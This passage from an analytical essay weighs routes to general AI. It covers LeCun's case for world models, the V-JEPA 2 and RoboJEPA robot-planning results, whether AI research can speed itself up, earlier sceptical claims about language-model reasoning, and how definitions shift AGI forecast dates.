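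A more serious objection is that agents may learn patterns specific to whatever generates their environments. The small model that Singh and colleagues trained improved much less on altered tasks from a separate source. Zhang and colleagues reply that controlled changes of rules are still the best way to develop and test adaptation, because real-world data rarely provide them. Even if so, this doesn't show that the adaptation will carry over to a real kitchen. Testers could hold back every environment from one generator, train agents on more and more of the others, and see whether performance on the withheld ones keeps rising. An early plateau would count heavily against this position.

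### LeCun's case for world models

On 16 September 2026, LeCun told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*, 2026). According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action, so an agent can use one to compare actions before taking any of them.

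LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people learn about the physical world. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a Vietnamese news report, gives his calculation. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at three bytes per token, which is more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the child's eyes send two megabytes a second to the brain, the child has taken in about 115 terabytes, nearly twice as much data as the model.

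However, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so much of the 115 terabytes is repetition. Children born blind receive almost none of this data and still learn to reason. The calculation makes it plausible that video contains much that text lacks, but it doesn't show that a system has to learn from video to become generally intelligent.

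LeCun also argues that a model should predict an abstract representation of a scene rather than the whole picture. Suppose a video shows a mug sliding off a table while a tree outside the window moves in the wind. The mug's position half a second later is fairly easy to predict, but predicting the position of every leaf is practically impossible. A model that generates the whole picture still has to produce the leaves. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead predicts a set of numbers that represents the scene and can include the mug but leave out the leaves.

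### How V-JEPA 2 learns and plans

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built a model of this kind at Meta, with LeCun as one of the authors. They first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video. In each clip they hid some areas. An encoder converted the visible areas into a representation, and a predictor had to work out the representation of the hidden ones. Leaving out some details, training minimizes

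‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁,

where x is the clip with areas hidden, y is the complete clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Ē is a running average of the encoder's recent versions. The double bars mean adding up the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers.

If the encoder gave every video the same representation, the predictor would always be right, but the model would have learned nothing. To help prevent this collapse, training treats Ē(y) as a fixed target and adjusts only E and P to match it.

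At this point the model can predict how scenes usually continue, but not how a robot's actions change them. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a second predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and the gripper's recorded positions. It learned to predict the next representation from the current one and the gripper's movement. The recordings weren't labeled with the task or whether the attempt succeeded.

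The robot can then plan toward a goal given as a picture. To pick up a cup, it receives an image of the gripper holding the cup and computes that image's representation. It then samples 800 possible movements and predicts the representation each would produce. Suppose a representation had only two numbers and the goal was (5, 2). If one movement leads to (4, 2) and another to (1, 3), their distances from the goal are 1 and 5, so the first is better. The robot draws new samples near the best ones, repeats this for ten rounds, makes the chosen movement, then looks again and plans the next. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan. With Cosmos, a model that generates video, planning took four minutes per movement even with a tenth as many samples.

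Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with ten attempts per task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating demonstrations, which they had fine-tuned on the same robot recordings.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
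| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are strong results for a robot in a new place with so little robot data. Oddly, the robot picked up and placed the box far more often than it grasped it in the separate grasping test. Either the two tests differed in more than difficulty, or 20 attempts were too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

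The robot also had a good deal of human help. In the pick-and-place tasks, people divided the job into stages by giving it two intermediate pictures as well as the final one. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Someone also has to supply a picture of the goal. In a home, it is easier to ask for a clean kitchen than to photograph one in advance.

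Longer plans are harder because errors accumulate, since each prediction starts from the previous one, and because the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With only ten choices at each step, there are a thousand three-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans.

### Do world models improve with scale?

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, published in October 2026, trained much larger models of this type, with up to 8 billion parameters, on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. They found that prediction error on unfamiliar scenes follows the formula

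L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C),

where C is the computation used in training, E is the error that would remain however much computation one added, and A, α and γ are constants fitted to the data. When they fitted the formula to models of up to 2 billion parameters, it predicted the errors of the two larger models quite accurately.

As computation increased, the models in simulation first learned to move the arm, then to move it while holding something, then to get around an obstacle, and finally to push an object toward a target. Pushing appeared only at about 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly a hundred times as many as moving the arm. However, the fitted value of E was already close to the largest models' error, so Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models have nearly reached the limit of their current data and training. Training the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two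 lowered E.

On a real arm, the largest RoboJEPA model was given only a picture of the desired result. It grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50%, and picked up and placed them in 27%. The vision-language-action model π0.5 scored 5%, 0% and 53% on the same tasks. Zholus and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the two models, because π0.5 received its instructions in words and had been fine-tuned on a robot dataset that was only part of RoboJEPA's training data. They suspect π0.5 failed at lifting because the verb "lift" was rare in that dataset.

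Other groups are working on long plans. *H-JEPA* (2026) describes a hierarchy of models in which the upper levels predict further ahead in less detail and set subgoals for the lower ones. The hierarchy outperformed planning at a single level, but its developers had not yet tested it in continuous control of a physical robot. *LeWAM* (2026) reports that its model averaged 46.2% success on long tasks, compared with 10.9% for earlier JEPA models, and planned about 32 times as fast. The model can also propose actions directly, as a vision-language-action model does, and use its predictions to choose among them.

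*From Generation to Simulation* (2026) points out that a JEPA's predictions are lists of numbers that nobody can view as a picture, which makes it hard to check a robot's predictions before it moves. Zholus and colleagues had to train a separate model to turn their predictions into video.

The main objection to LeCun's position, though, is that language models have done better at physical tasks than it would suggest. GPT-6 Astra can control a simulated arm without a robot model, and its notes in ARC-AGI-3 amounted to a small model of the game. It still struggled with precise handling and contact, so the results don't refute LeCun, but they make it hard to maintain that a language model can't represent how a situation will change. Meanwhile, no JEPA has matched reasoning models in mathematics or programming.

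The two approaches may also merge. Singh and colleagues had a language model predict the terminal's output during training, and the model then coped much better with altered environments, even though it hadn't trained in any. Learning to predict consequences therefore seems to help, whether or not the prediction takes the form LeCun prefers. His stronger claim, that a new architecture is necessary, would be doubtful if reasoning models learned to handle unfamiliar homes reliably from about as much robot data as a JEPA needs.

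### AI systems that do AI research

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described a future "country of geniuses", which he imagines as 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. Xataka reports that LeCun called the idea complete nonsense, arguing that a language model has an enormous memory but doesn't invent new solutions. If Amodei is right, nobody needs to know today whether AGI requires better environments or a new architecture, because AI systems that do research could try both.

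The argument depends on AI being able to do most of the research, and on each improvement making the next one easier. Even if both are partly true, progress may be limited. Suppose a research project takes ten days, with eight spent programming and running experiments and two spent deciding what to try and judging the results. If AI agents do the programming and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 days, a speedup of about 3.6 times. Even if that work took no time, the project would still take two days.

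A second calculation shows what it would take for the process to sustain itself. Let each improvement lead to a further one r times as large. The total is then

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r),

as long as r is below 1. With r = 0.5, the feedback doubles the original gain and then dies out. With r = 0.9, it multiplies the gain by ten. Only when r reaches 1 does progress continue without further help from people.

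Nobody has measured r directly, but experiments give some idea of which parts of research AI can do. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in July 2026 handled the engineering well, which corresponds to the eight days of work in the example, but they were poor at choosing and judging ideas, which corresponds to the other two. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra also fell short when Epoch AI tried them on its own staff's work.

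The best evidence on the other side comes from mathematics, where Astra solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. This also counts against LeCun's remark about invention, unless "new" excludes new combinations of known methods, which would rule out much of human mathematics too. But a computer can check a proof in Lean, whereas a new way to train a model may take weeks of expensive experiments to test. Success in mathematics is therefore stronger evidence that AI can make discoveries than that it can speed up its own development.

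The evidence that AI agents' research can improve later models would be better if reviewers accepted a series of agent-written papers without knowing who wrote them, and the methods in those papers then measurably improved the next model. If stronger models kept getting better at engineering but not at choosing what to investigate, the feedback from their research to later models would probably remain weak.

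### What has become of earlier sceptical claims

Some sceptics have argued that language models fail at simple things in ways that more training won't really fix. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a blog post about models from early 2025 and before, gives many examples. The writer asked several models to find the shortest solution to a sliding puzzle with nine squares, three of them empty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made pieces disappear and come back. GPT-4.5 moved pieces around until they were in place and claimed that 30 moves was the minimum, but a solver found a solution with 15. When the writer instead began by asking Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm and then wrote a program that found a 15-move solution.

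This suggests that Claude had learned the method but failed to use it, much as agents in later experiments overlooked a file that contained the solution to their task. The writer concludes that such models can't handle the kind of novelty that AGI would face, and adds that future models' success on these same tests would not be evidence against this, because developers could train the models on them. That is a fair point about published puzzles, but the claim then needs another test that could prove it wrong. Private games with undisclosed rules are a reasonable choice, and Astra did very well on them when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

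Gary Marcus cited the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi as a reason for doubt, but newer models have completed it, at least in individual trials. ARC Prize expected AI to play its games far less efficiently than people, which proved wrong for the strongest models. Marcus also wanted AI to combine adaptability with a computer's reliability, and models still fall short of that, as the altered terminals and the broken dishes show.

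Outsiders also can't tell from the high scores how intelligent Astra is by Chollet's definition, because they don't know how much it had practised on similar games.

### How the definition moves the date

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because they concern different events.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a short list of tests, none of them physical | August 2028 |
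| Metaculus, first general AI system | One system passes a harder list, which includes assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |

The Metaculus dates are the forecasters' medians in July 2026. They are about four years apart, but the model car requirement can't account for the whole difference because the second list also includes a harder conversation test.

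The Forecasting Research Institute's definition has the latest date in the table, even though it excludes physical work. Breadth and reliability therefore seem to matter more than physical tasks. A system has to assemble the car only once, whereas the institute's definition covers nearly all the non-physical work in a range of occupations. The groups of forecasters also differ, which may explain some of the gap between the dates.

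The 2050 median also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. An expert who gives that an 80% chance and names 2050 as the conditional median is giving AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Quoting the date without the condition implies a 50% chance.

The forecasting group AI Futures gives much earlier dates for an automated coder, an AI that could take over the programming in AI development. Both forecasts could be right, because automated programming might arrive within a few years and speed up research considerably while many other occupations still depend on knowledge that is hard to write down or on work that no program can check. The forecasts conflict only if automated programming quickly leads to the automation of all other work, which is the conclusion of the argument about AI research.

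### Does AGI need a body?

Most current definitions of AGI, including those from Morris and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute, leave out physical work, with good reason. A person who becomes paralysed can still prove a theorem or plan a project, so control of muscles can't be essential to general intelligence. A system that did all intellectual work as well as people would also greatly change the world, even if it couldn't do physical work.

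People who say AGI needs a body may mean one of two things. The first is that a general system should be able to do the full range of human jobs, many of which involve handling objects. This depends on how "general" is defined, so no experiment can settle it. The second is that a system can't properly understand the world unless it has acted in it. The fact that paralysed people understand the world doesn't refute this claim, since most of them had years of physical experience before they were paralysed.

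V-JEPA 2 offers some evidence on the second claim. It learned mostly by watching, from more than a million hours of video and less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. It still needed the robot recordings because it could not learn from video alone what a given movement of the gripper would do. If its success extends to harder tasks, a system may be able to learn most of what it needs to know about the physical world by observation, with only a little experience of each new body. That experience doesn't have to be its own, since other people had recorded the robot's movements before the model existed.
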